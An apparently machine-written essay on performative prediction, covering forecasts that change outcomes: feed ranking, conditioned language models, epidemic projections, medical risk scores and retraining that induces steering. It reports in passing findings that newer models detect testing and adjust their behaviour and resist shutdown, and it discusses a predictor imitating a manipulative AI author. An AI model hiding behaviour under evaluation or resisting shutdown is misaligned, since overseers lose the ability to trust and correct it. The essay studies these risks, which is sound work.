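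In a field experiment during the 2020 US election campaign, researchers working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change detectably. Gauthier and colleagues got a different result in a 2023 experiment on X, published in *Nature* in 2026. They randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and moved opinions on several issues in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. One reason was that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

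The increase in engagement is steering, because the ranking selects posts for engagement. The change in opinions is harder to classify. The weights published in 2023 include none for political views, so the change may have been a side effect. Users also could not fully refuse the ranking's influence by turning it off, because they still followed accounts it had led them to.

### Asking a language model for success

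A search doesn't need a list of options. Hubinger and colleagues wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* in January 2023, when GPT-3.5 was current. The paper treats a language model as a predictor of what will turn up on the internet, so a prompt works as a condition on the prediction. Someone who wants good research could give the model the opening of an excellent paper dated 2050 and let it predict the rest.

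Asking for a rare success selects strongly among the ways it could come about. Suppose that in the predicted future a misaligned AI writes one paper in 1,000 and people write the rest. A human paper has a 1 in 100,000 chance of looking like a complete solution to AI safety. A paper by the misaligned AI, which writes to impress, has a 1 in 10 chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the AI wrote a paper that looks like a complete solution is

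$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.1}{0.001 \times 0.1 + 0.999 \times 0.00001} \approx 91\%$$

An accurate predictor would therefore usually continue the paper as that AI would, and perhaps reproduce its attempt to manipulate readers. It could do this without goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues compare inferring the paper's author to inferring who played an extraordinarily strong chess game from its record. The players were probably people if the game is from 1990, but almost certainly machines if it is from 2022. GPT-3.5 already made this kind of inference when it wrote an article about the future of AI that ended by attributing the article to an AI writer.

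Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for work that people could plausibly have produced, and never for more than the model can do, because asking for more makes an AI author more likely without improving the answer. They weren't sure that models of the time predicted the future at all. A related model often classified news articles dated after 2022 as fake, but it could classify an article dated 2050 as fake and the same article dated 2100 as real.

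The paper is now partly out of date. Developers train today's leading models extensively with reinforcement learning after the models have learned to predict text, so a prompt now goes to a system that has also been rewarded for results. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that newer models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, and that some resist being shut down before they finish a task. The researchers suspect that both the imitation of human text and the later training contribute to this behaviour. These findings are a good reason not to treat a current chatbot as a pure predictor, but they can't show what a pure predictor would do.

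### What training for action does to prediction

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured how training for action affects prediction. They compared two language models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions that developers had trained further using human ratings of their answers. The further training made the models better assistants but worse at predicting text, even chat transcripts, the kind of text they were meant to produce. More training on the test material did not close the gap.

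The trained versions were very good at predicting their own writing. On text they had written, they gave their top choice for the next word or word fragment an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with less than 70% for the original models. When Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common run of ten words or fragments appeared in 60 of them on average.

Li and colleagues suggest that an agent carrying out a long plan has to rely on its own later steps, so it does better by keeping to a few familiar paths, while a predictor has to leave some probability for everything people might write. If that is right, training one model to do both jobs will make it a somewhat less accurate predictor, and developers would do better to keep a separate predictor for the agent to consult. The evidence covers only a few models that are now old and one kind of training,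 with no repeated runs from different random starts, so it doesn't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable.

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) examines the reverse question, whether learning to predict makes an agent act better. At 710 decision points in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, it measures whether a model gives the true next observation a higher probability than a wrong one, and separately measures the model's choice of action. The separate scores matter because a model could learn that opening a fridge reveals its contents and still open a cupboard when told to find the milk. Agents like the one in *Social World Models* already use the division of labour that Li and colleagues recommend.

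### Training forecasts for the decisions they feed

Many operations researchers would reject the separation of forecast and decision altogether. They see little point in reducing errors that don't affect anyone's choices. *Decision-focused learning*, which Elmachtoub and Grigas helped to develop under the name "smart predict, then optimize", trains a model on the cost of the decisions that follow from its forecasts:

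$$\ell(f, y) = C\big(a(f), y\big) - \min_{a} C(a, y)$$

Here $a(f)$ is the action someone takes after the forecast $f$, $y$ is the outcome, and $C(a,y)$ is the cost of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. The loss is the extra cost compared with the best possible action.

A hypothetical dam manager opens a spillway whenever the forecast inflow exceeds 100 units. The true inflow is 95 on Monday and 101 on Tuesday. Model A forecasts 60 and 102, and model B forecasts 95 and 99. Model B is far more accurate, with a total squared error of 4 against 1,226, but a manager using it would leave the spillway closed on Tuesday, when it should be open. Model A leads to the right action on both days, so it scores better under decision-focused learning.

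This makes good sense for a manager with one known decision and a model too simple to be accurate everywhere, because it makes the model accurate where she needs it to be. The training data are old inflow records, so training can't reward the model for changing the river.

This makes the forecast unsafe for other people to use. A ferry company that stops sailing when inflow is above 80 would see model A's forecast of 60 on Monday and sail when the actual inflow was 95. The number is now an instruction to the dam manager rather than an estimate of inflow. This is steering by the definition used so far, because training selected the model for the results of her decisions, although she asked for it and supplied the costs. Publishing the output as a recommendation to open or close the spillway would be more honest than calling it a forecast.

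The advantage also shrinks as forecasts improve, because exact probabilities would serve the manager and the ferry company equally well.

### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI developers could build *tools* instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Such a tool would calculate which action best serves a goal and show the user its reasoning and the alternatives.

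The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents. For example, a trading firm that waits for a person to approve each trade loses to one that doesn't. Agents should also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that competitive systems would have to run experiments and adapt as they go. Their design leaves such activity to the scaffold around the predictor.

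Gwern's argument about competition is convincing, but it concerns what people will choose to build and doesn't show that a tool is secretly an agent. Karnofsky's example of a tool, Google Maps, searches through routes and picks one because it should be fast, so by the definition used here it is actually a planner whose output is advice. It is fairly safe because it searches only among roads, so it can't suggest anything worse than a bad route, and the driver can look at the map and go another way.

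A person can stay in place and still lose the freedom to refuse. If the dam official approves the top-ranked release for 300 days without opening the table, replacing her with the rule would change nothing. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that if people act only on predictions that look good to them, a prediction needs only to *look* good to be acted on, and people are poor judges of complicated futures.

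In *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* (Communications of the ACM), Felin and Sako also question how far prediction can go towards making decisions. They argue that predictions rely on past data, while the most important decisions often go against the data. Investors and hotel experts dismissed Airbnb because nothing suggested that travellers would stay in strangers' homes. The founders thought the real obstacle was trust, so they built a ratings system, which created the missing evidence.

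Part of their case is weaker now. They relied on a set of puzzles called ARC, on which people then did better than any AI system, but AI scores on the first version of the test have risen sharply since late 2024. The Airbnb example is more convincing, although it is one success picked in hindsight, and many founders who ignored the data went bankrupt. It does identify a real limit. The dam's rule can choose only among the releases that somebody listed, which do not include paying farmers upstream to let their fields flood. But a planner that could write its own list and run its own trials would escape this limit and search far more widely.

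Whether a searched predictor is dangerous depends on facts that people can check, including where the search happens and how wide it is. If the search is in published code, a town can read the costs and change them. Reading the code won't reveal a search inside the network, though the official's announcement that she will halve every release might. Operators can estimate the damage from a wide search by comparing each chosen plan's predicted cost with its actual cost. A growing gap means that the search is finding the predictor's mistakes.

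Finally, people have to be able to refuse the result. The town could record how often its officials depart from the top recommendation, and whether they have the time and information to do so. It could also occasionally slip a plainly bad release into the top position during a drill to see whether anyone stops it.

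## What happened when people acted on epidemic forecasts and medical risk scores

Overruling a search helps only if a search is taking place, but a predictor that nobody selected for its effects can still change what people do, for better or worse. Epidemics and medicine can help show which changes are good and which are bad, because people in both fields act on forecasts and record deaths afterwards.

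### An epidemic model with people who read the forecast

The simplest epidemic model sorts a population into people who are susceptible to a disease, infected with it, or recovered and immune. Its main quantity is the *reproduction number* $R$, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. If each infection lasts a week, then

$$I_{t+1} = R\,\frac{S_t}{N}\,I_t$$

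Here $I_t$ is the number of people infected in week $t$, $S_t$ is the number still susceptible, and $N$ is the population size. Each week, newly infected people leave the susceptible group and the previous week's patients recover.

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 with 100 people infected and $R = 2$, there are 198, 384 and 716 new infections in the next three weeks. Growth then slows because more contacts are with people who are already immune. Weekly infections peak at 2,017 in week six, and by the end about 8,700 people have caught the disease.

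Now suppose residents read a forecast of the peak, $F$, and cut their contacts by 1% for every 50 infections in it:

$$R(F) = 2\left(1 - \frac{F}{5000}\right)$$

If the health department publishes a forecast of 2,000, residents cut their contacts by 40% and $R$ falls to 1.2.

| Published peak | Reproduction number | Actual peak | Total infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2,017 | 8,700 |
| 1,017 | 1.59 | 1,018 | 6,900 |
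| 2,000 | 1.2 | 248 | 3,600 |

The forecast of 2,000 was about eight times too high, but it was a nearly perfect prediction of what would have happened if people had not acted. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses disease forecasts as an example of this, since a forecast that prompts drastic action can look mistaken in hindsight.

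The self-consistent forecast of 1,017 is almost exactly right, but the peak that follows it is four times as high as the peak that follows a forecast of 2,000. A ministry that promoted its forecasters for accuracy would promote the one whose town had more infections. The lower peak alone doesn't make 2,000 the better number to publish, because cutting contacts by 40% closes shops and keeps children at home, and the table leaves out those harms.

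After the epidemic, a critic could fairly ask whether the department had exaggerated. The department can't tell from the peak of 248 alone, but it can rerun the model with the contacts people actually had. With $R$ at 1.2 to reflect those contacts, the model gives 248, so it was sound. If it had still given 2,000, the critic would have been right.

The toy town leaves out people's reactions to the epidemic itself. Residents who see their neighbours fall ill may stay at home without reading any forecast.

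### The Ebola projection of 2014

By the end of August 2014, West Africa had reported 3,685 cases of Ebola. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a spreadsheet model to estimate how many more would follow. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues published the results that September in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. The model projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases.

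The same paper had a second projection, in which the epidemic would almost be over by that date if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or in other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone. The arithmetic behind this is simple. The model assumed that patients are infectious for six days. A patient at home without isolation infected 0.3 people a day, or 1.8 in all. The daily figures were 0.03 for a patient at home or in the community with precautions and 0.02 for one in a treatment unit, which come to 0.18 and 0.12. In late August the model had 10% of Liberian patients in treatment units and 8% in the safer community settings, so the average patient infected

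$$0.10 \times 0.12 + 0.08 \times 0.18 + 0.82 \times 1.8 \approx 1.5$$

others. With 25% in treatment units and 45% in safer community settings, the average falls to 0.65. The epidemic then shrinks about as fast as it had grown, as Meltzer and colleagues found.

They also estimated that new cases would peak at 1,335 a day if the expansion of treatment units began on 23 September, and at 4,178 a day if it began a month later.

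The no-action figure was far too high for Liberia. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the projections with the cases reported by 27 December 2014.

| Country | Projected without further action | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

CDC explained in its *Questions and Answers* (2015) that the first estimates showed what could happen if nobody acted, and that people then did a great deal. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, reports that CDC's leaders and US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid, partly because of the model, and that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of CDC's role, calls the projection key to the speed and scale of the response.

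These are CDC's assessments of its own work, and some of its figures complicate them. Weekly cases in Liberia peaked at about 600 in mid-September, before CDC published the projection on 26 September. Officials had been using the model internally since early that month, but new treatment units take time to build, so the projection is very unlikely to have started the decline. It may have helped keep cases falling afterwards.

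Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, looked at an earlier date, 31 October, for which the model had projected about 23,000 Liberian cases. The country had reported 6,525 by then. They estimated that treatment units alone had prevented 2,244 cases since 23 September. The later CDC assessment estimated that treatment units, community care and safe burials together prevented 9,097 cases, a little over half of the gap of about 16,500 between projected and reported cases. The rest must come from other changes in behaviour or from errors in the projection. The estimate of prevented cases also comes from the same model as the projection.

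In *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, Chretien, Riley and George (2015) reviewed 66 studies and found 22 models that forecast case numbers assuming no further response. Eighteen of them forecast too many cases. Most of those models can't have influenced governments as the CDC's did, so the forecasts' own influence is a poor explanation for such a common error. A more likely explanation is that families and communities reacted to the deaths around them. Models that included a slowdown in case growth over time, by whatever method, had errors about 90% smaller. Errors grew by 29% for every extra week of lead time.

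Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues wrote that it might be more appropriate to limit projections to about three months, and that the higher figures would become very unlikely as aid arrived. But they also published a figure for nearly five months ahead, 1.4 million Ebola cases, which people would remember. If someone chose that horizon because the figure was frightening, that was steering, but nobody can tell from the spreadsheet why the horizon was chosen.

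Sierra Leone reported more cases than the model had projected if no further action were taken. A warning therefore doesn't always prevent the outcome it predicts.

### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published their ninth report on COVID-19. They simulated individual people moving through homes, schools and workplaces, assuming a reproduction number of 2.4. If nobody did anything, a condition they called unlikely, they projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

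It also projected that a moderate response of isolating the sick, quarantining their households and protecting the elderly would roughly halve deaths, but that patients would still need about eight times as many intensive-care beds as there were. Ferguson and colleagues therefore recommended stricter measures to push the reproduction number below 1. The British government announced a lockdown a week later.

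By March 2022 the United Kingdom had recorded more than 160,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive test. The forecast of 510,000 deaths could not be tested, because the country did not carry on as normal, though critics often call it a failed forecast. In a 2020 paper in the *BMJ*, researchers at the University of Edinburgh re-ran the model's code and found that it would have forecast the first wave well with a reproduction number of about 3.5. On that evidence, the original report's mistake was to assume that the virus spread more slowly than it did. This result supports the model's account of an epidemic under restrictions. It gives less support to the figure of 510,000, which assumes that people would not change their behaviour even as hundreds of thousands died.

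The report's effect on policy is also uncertain. Italy had locked down a week before it appeared, and many British people were already staying at home before the government told them to. However, the report advocated its recommended policy openly, and a minister who disagreed could still use the projections.

### Short forecasts and stated conditions

One way epidemiologists deal with readers who react to forecasts is to forecast only a few weeks ahead. Most people who will be in hospital with the disease next week have already caught it, so a forecast published today can do little to change their number. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began in April 2020, combined many teams' forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths one to four weeks ahead.

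The other way is to publish scenario projections, which give outcomes under stated conditions without predicting that those conditions will hold. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, guidance from a network of modellers and health departments, treats the distinction between forecasts and scenario projections as basic to using models in an outbreak. A hospital staffing its wards for next week needs a forecast, while a government deciding whether to vaccinate children needs to compare the winter with and without vaccination.

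The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began work in December 2020. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 rounds of its projections, 14 of them public. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two uncertain conditions at two levels each. One condition might be whether vaccination reached 70% or 80% of people, and the other whether a new variant spread slightly or much more easily than the old one. Four to nine teams then projected the epidemic under each combination, and the hub pooled their results.

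The scenarios went out of date quickly. In 7 of the 14 public rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Omicron emerged while the hub was preparing its tenth round, which it never released.

### Scoring a projection whose condition failed

Scoring these projections takes some care. Suppose the toy town's health department had published a 95% interval of 1,500 to 2,500 for the peak. A standard score for an interval from $l$ to $u$ is

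$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(y-u,\,0)$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $\alpha$ is the probability left outside the interval, here 0.05. Lower is better. The first term penalises wide intervals, and the others penalise a miss by 40 times its size. With an actual peak of 248, the department's score is 1,000 + 40 × 1,252 = 51,080. A peak of 2,017 would have given it 1,000. Nearly all of the penalty comes from people having listened.

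Howerton and colleagues used a weighted average of such scores, but they first removed most of the projections whose conditions had not been met. They dropped every week after an unexpected variant made up half of US infections, which removed 20% of the projection weeks. They then kept only the remaining scenarios closest to the actual vaccination rates and variants. This left about 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

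On those, the pooled projections did fairly well. Their 95% intervals contained the actual number of hospital admissions 80% of the time, compared with 42% for a typical single team. For admissions, they scored 39% better than a simple rule that assumes no change, but 41% worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which could use much newer data.

The projections were worse at forecasting when the epidemic would change direction. The pooled projection identified only 24% of the periods in which the epidemic was growing, when a warning is most useful. In the summer of 2021 it missed both the timing and the size of the wave caused by the Delta variant. Howerton and colleagues think this was partly because people had relaxed when cases were low. But projections from the same rounds correctly indicated that Delta would probably cause a resurgence, and officials could use that information.

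With this scoring method, forecasters don't lose marks when people heed a warning, so it is better than comparing every projection with what happened. But evaluators have to know which conditions held. In three early rounds, one condition was how far people and governments would keep up distancing and similar measures, and the evaluators didn't have the data to check it. So the method is weakest on human behaviour, the condition a published projection is most likely to change.

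Some good scores may also have been due to luck. If the models were sound, the projections with the most realistic conditions should have scored best, but they did so in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, a projection from a less realistic scenario, or from weeks after a new variant had made it outdated, did at least as well.

Comparing projections with what happened can't test the projected difference between two scenarios, because only one of them can happen, as with the patient choosing between two treatments. The hub's projections informed the US decision in September 2022 to recommend new boosters for a wide range of ages, but later counts of admissions could not show how many admissions the boosters had prevented.

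### Machine-learned epidemic models

The CDC now has a permanent forecasting centre, and shared software makes new forecasting hubs easier to set up. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* cites a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories wanted predictive modelling to inform decisions in the next emergency. Because hubs combine forecasts rather than methods, they can use both machine-learned models and older types.

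In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke published PandemicLLM, a language model that uses recent case data and descriptions of a state's policies, vaccinations and variants to predict whether hospital admissions will rise or fall over the next few weeks. That year, Google researchers used a language model to write forecasting programs for COVID-19 admissions, test them on past data and keep improving the best ones. In a retrospective test, 14 of the programs beat the CDC hub's pooled forecast.

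That search could not reward steering, because the admissions had already happened. The same search could reward steering if an agency ran it on live public forecasts, as in the earlier example of the two flood models.

A machine-learned model is trained on records from years when people reacted to the disease and to forecasts of it, so it learns an average reaction mixed in with the biology. This can help it forecast next week. But users can't simply set contacts back to normal, as they can in an SIR model, to estimate what would happen if people did nothing, because the records contain hardly any examples of that.

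### A risk score that harms the patients it ranks lowest

Epidemic warnings tend to bring help to the people in danger. But when a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, doctors sometimes use predictions to reserve it for people with good prospects.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example. A medical centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It trains a model on its records to predict who will live six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them poor odds, and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The centre has taken the treatment away from the patients it was helping.

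Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for the survival of those with slow tumours.

| Tumour | Model's forecast of survival | Survive, before the model | Survive, after the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Twenty more people die within six months. The model's predictions exactly matched the centre's old records, but everyone in those records received the treatment, so the model did not estimate what would happen to a patient without it.

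van Amsterdam and colleagues define harm by comparing each group with its own past. When $Y=1$ is a good outcome, a model harms the group with feature $x$ if

$$p_f(Y=1 \mid X=x) \;<\; p_0(Y=1 \mid X=x)$$

where $p_0$ is the probability under the old treatment policy and $p_f$ is the probability once the model guides treatment. For fast-growing tumours, 20% is less than 40%, so the model is harmful. The definition covers only the outcome that the model predicts. It would not count side effects, or a benefit that both policies missed.

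### Accuracy before and after

The usual way to monitor such a model is to check whether it still ranks patients correctly. The standard measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

At the cancer centre, the AUC was 0.60 before the model came into use. Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow tumours, 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast ones, and the AUC rose to 0.71. A hospital board that looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than before. van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling when its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. Their definition is looser than Merton's, since the model's ranking of patients became more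 accurate but its forecast of 40% did not come true.

Suppose doctors use a model that predicts heart attacks to give a drug to the patients at highest risk. Without the drug, 10 of 100 low-risk patients and 40 of 100 high-risk patients would have a heart attack. The drug halves the number in the high-risk group to 20. The model's AUC then falls from 0.70 to 0.60, because the drug has made the two groups more alike. If the board withdrew the model for poor performance, 20 more people would have heart attacks.

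| Model | AUC before | AUC after | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer survival | 0.60 | 0.71 | 20 more deaths |
| Heart attacks | 0.70 | 0.60 | 20 fewer heart attacks |

Another check, *calibration*, tests whether 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of surviving do survive. It detects the change at the cancer centre, where only 20% of those patients survive. But it also flags the heart model, because only 20% of the patients given a 40% risk of a heart attack now have one. Calibration can therefore show that treatment changed outcomes, but not whether the change was good. And if the centre retrained its model on the new deaths, the forecast would drop to 20% and calibration would look perfect again, but the patients would still go untreated.

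van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if, for every group, either the treatment stayed the same or it had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That goes a little too far. Suppose the cancer centre had stopped treating the patients with *slow* tumours. Their survival would have stayed at 60%, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 100 people would have escaped the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them, which is what the centre wanted in the first place.

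The proofs cover a simple case with two groups of patients and an old policy that treated everyone or no one. In that case, someone who knows the old policy and whether the model predicts a good or bad outcome can tell from the change in AUC whether there was harm. At the cancer centre, which used to treat everyone and predicts survival, a rising AUC means harm. Outside this simple case, the AUC can change for many other reasons, such as a different mix of patients.

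The paper contains no patient data, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but its simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming unusually strong treatment effects. It also gives a similar example from practice, in which doctors use small-cell lung cancer scores, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. Whether this harms those patients depends on how much the treatment would have helped, which the score doesn't include. The paper adds that monitoring plans from US and European drug regulators deal mainly with predictive performance.

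### Why the two kinds of influence differ

When people act on an epidemic warning, they can save lives and make the forecast wrong. Acting on a cancer score can instead cause deaths while making the score's ranking more accurate. Neither model had any goals. Consequence-invariant training would not have changed the cancer model, and Bengio and colleagues' bound would not cover the deaths because it covers only harm from a predictor's hidden aims. A model's influence can therefore do serious harm without any intent, and removing intent does not prevent that harm.

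The good case differs from the bad one in whether the action that follows the forecast helps the people it concerns. In the toy town, a worse forecast led to more protection, but at the cancer centre it led to less protection for the patients who had the most to gain from it. Whether the forecast comes true doesn't separate the two cases either. The levee fund forecast fulfilled itself and protected a town, while a false alarm that empties a safe hospital defeats itself, in a sense, and hurts people.

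The centre wrongly treated a forecast of how patients would do as a forecast of how much treatment would help them. A better model would give two numbers for each patient.

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

Anyone reading this table would give radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours. As many people would survive as under the old policy, with half as much radiotherapy. But the centre had always treated everyone, so no amount of training on its records could produce the right-hand column, which shows outcomes without treatment. Those numbers would have to come from a randomised trial, or from hospitals that had treated similar patients differently.

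### Testing the decision and not only the forecast

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing the use of a model as one would test a drug. In a *cluster randomised trial*, chance decides which doctors or clinics get the model, and researchers compare how all their patients do. Randomising whole clinics matters because a doctor who has seen the scores for some patients may start to treat the others differently. In the cancer example, about 100 of every 200 patients would survive in clinics without the model and 80 in clinics with it. Nobody would need to look at the AUC.

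Comparing the same clinic before and after it adopts a model is cheaper than a trial but gives weaker evidence, since a new drug or a bad winter could account for the difference. A trial tests only one model with one rule for using it, so if the clinic later changes its threshold for treatment, the new policy is untested. Forecasting outcomes under each treatment is more flexible, but the forecasts can be wrong in ways that only a trial would reveal.

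This kind of evidence is much harder to collect for epidemics. A health ministry could send a forecast to some districts and not others, as researchers did with monsoon forecasts in Telangana. But a district that acts on an epidemic warning also protects its neighbours, whereas a village's response to a monsoon forecast doesn't affect the rain elsewhere. The comparison would therefore understate the benefit of the epidemic forecast. In a fast outbreak, few ministers would agree to withhold a warning at random. Ministries could still record what people did after each forecast, including how much contact they had and when it changed. The evaluators of the Scenario Modeling Hub lacked this information.

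## Whether the separation survives retraining on affected data

If the cancer centre retrained its model, the new version would be fitted to records of deaths that the old one had helped cause. Whether retraining creates pressure to steer depends on how the developers use the new records. In this table, the pressure increases from top to bottom.

| What developers do | Can a model do better by changing outcomes? |
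|---|---|
| Fit it once to old records | No, because the outcomes came before the model |
| Refit it to records that an earlier version affected | No, because each fit takes the records as given |
| Keep whichever model scored best in use | Yes, each time they choose |
| Reward it for outcomes that its forecasts can affect | Yes, at every update |

Even old records contain the effects of people's decisions. Krueger and colleagues describe a 2015 model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk from pneumonia. Their risk was lower because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. The model had not influenced anyone when its makers trained it, but a doctor who treated these patients less because of its predictions would have put them in danger.

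### A false forecast that makes the next one easier

Krueger and colleagues wanted to know which training methods would lead a model to change its own data. In their first test, a model predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero at the next step.

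Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. A model that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. A model that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has an average squared error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the other. The false forecast adds about 0.25 to the error now and reduces it by 1 at the next step.

Ordinary gradient training passed the test. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the error on the current numbers, and that error is always lowest when the prediction is zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Learners whose predictions had drifted above 0.5 had smaller errors, so the procedure copied them, and the false forecast often spread. The loss function was the same in both cases. Failures were more common when the population was large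 and copying was frequent.

A second test used a game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it should never cooperate. Population-based training again produced learners that cooperated.

One method failed this test without any copying. It kept an average of the rewards that had followed each move and usually played the move with the higher average. Because it tended to repeat its moves, most of its cooperative moves came just after another cooperative move, when the reward was 0, and most of its selfish moves came after a selfish one, when the reward was −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked better, although the benefit came from the previous move. In 10 of 30 runs, the method kept cooperating most of the time. This happened only when Krueger and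 colleagues started it with a favourable history, and without one it always learned to be selfish. Still, a forecasting service that compared its average errors in bold months and cautious months could make the same mistake.

### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article each reader will click and puts one article at the top of the page. Seeing an article increases that type of reader's interest in similar articles. Readers who like what they see visit more often, and the others visit less often. The simulation is built so that every recommender changes its audience, and the experiment tested whether selecting recommenders for accuracy makes the change larger.

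With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers shifted sooner. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

More accurate recommenders might simply cause more change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared equally accurate recommenders. The selected ones caused more drift than the others above 60% accuracy and less below it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit their effect on the audience. If so, a developer who tests a weak model and finds no steering learns little about a stronger one. But the 60% figure comes from one crude simulation, and the results held only when the mix of readers changed faster than their interests. Nobody appears to have published similar tests on a large language model, so it is unclear whether such models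 have a threshold.

### Moving models between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and regularly moves them between copies. The imaginary flood agency could swap its two models between the valleys every day. If one model's forecasts led dam operators to steady the river today, the other model would have the easier river to predict tomorrow, so the first would gain no advantage in the comparison.

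In the simple tests, this reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary training, and the learner that had misread its own averages passed every time. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

On the news site, swapping made no significant difference to the drift when Krueger and colleagues combined it with population-based training, and mainly slowed learning when they didn't. They think the audiences had become so different that a recommender moved to a new one faced a new task. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another. An agency may be able to swap models between two similar valleys, but a central bank has only one economy.

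### Hospital models that spoil their own data

Refitting without selection does not train a model to steer, but it can still make the model much worse. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this with the records of 130,000 critical care admissions in two health systems. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care.

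When a model flags a patient, doctors may step in and save him. The new records then show a patient with dangerous symptoms who survived, and a model fitted to them underestimates the danger of those symptoms.

Vaid and colleagues fixed each mortality model's *sensitivity* at 90%, meaning that it flagged 90% of the patients who would die. They measured its *specificity*, the share of the other patients it correctly left unflagged. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. A model that started at 80% specificity would have raised 200 false alarms per 1,000 survivors before retraining and 272 to 512 afterwards.

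A model can also spoil another model's data. When the hospital used a kidney model and then built a mortality model from the resulting records, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When it used both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The patients in this study were real, but the doctors' responses were simulated, so the losses in an actual hospital could be larger or smaller. Vaid and colleagues recommend simulating the retraining plan at each hospital before using a model. They also recommend recording when a prediction changed a patient's care, because otherwise developers can't tell patients who were never in danger from those whom doctors saved.

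Retraining can help when most of the change in the data comes from something other than the model's predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The model, trained on 2016 and 2017 data, had an average AUC of 0.875 over the next six years. Retraining it twice a year raised that to 0.893. The original model deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022, when the pandemic changed who came to hospital.

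Scotland has had to build a new model from records that an old one may have affected. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of a score for a patient's risk of emergency admission. Family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might act on them. If a doctor's extra attention keeps a frail patient out of hospital, frailty will look less dangerous in the records. A model trained on those records might then score similar patients too low to prompt the same attention.

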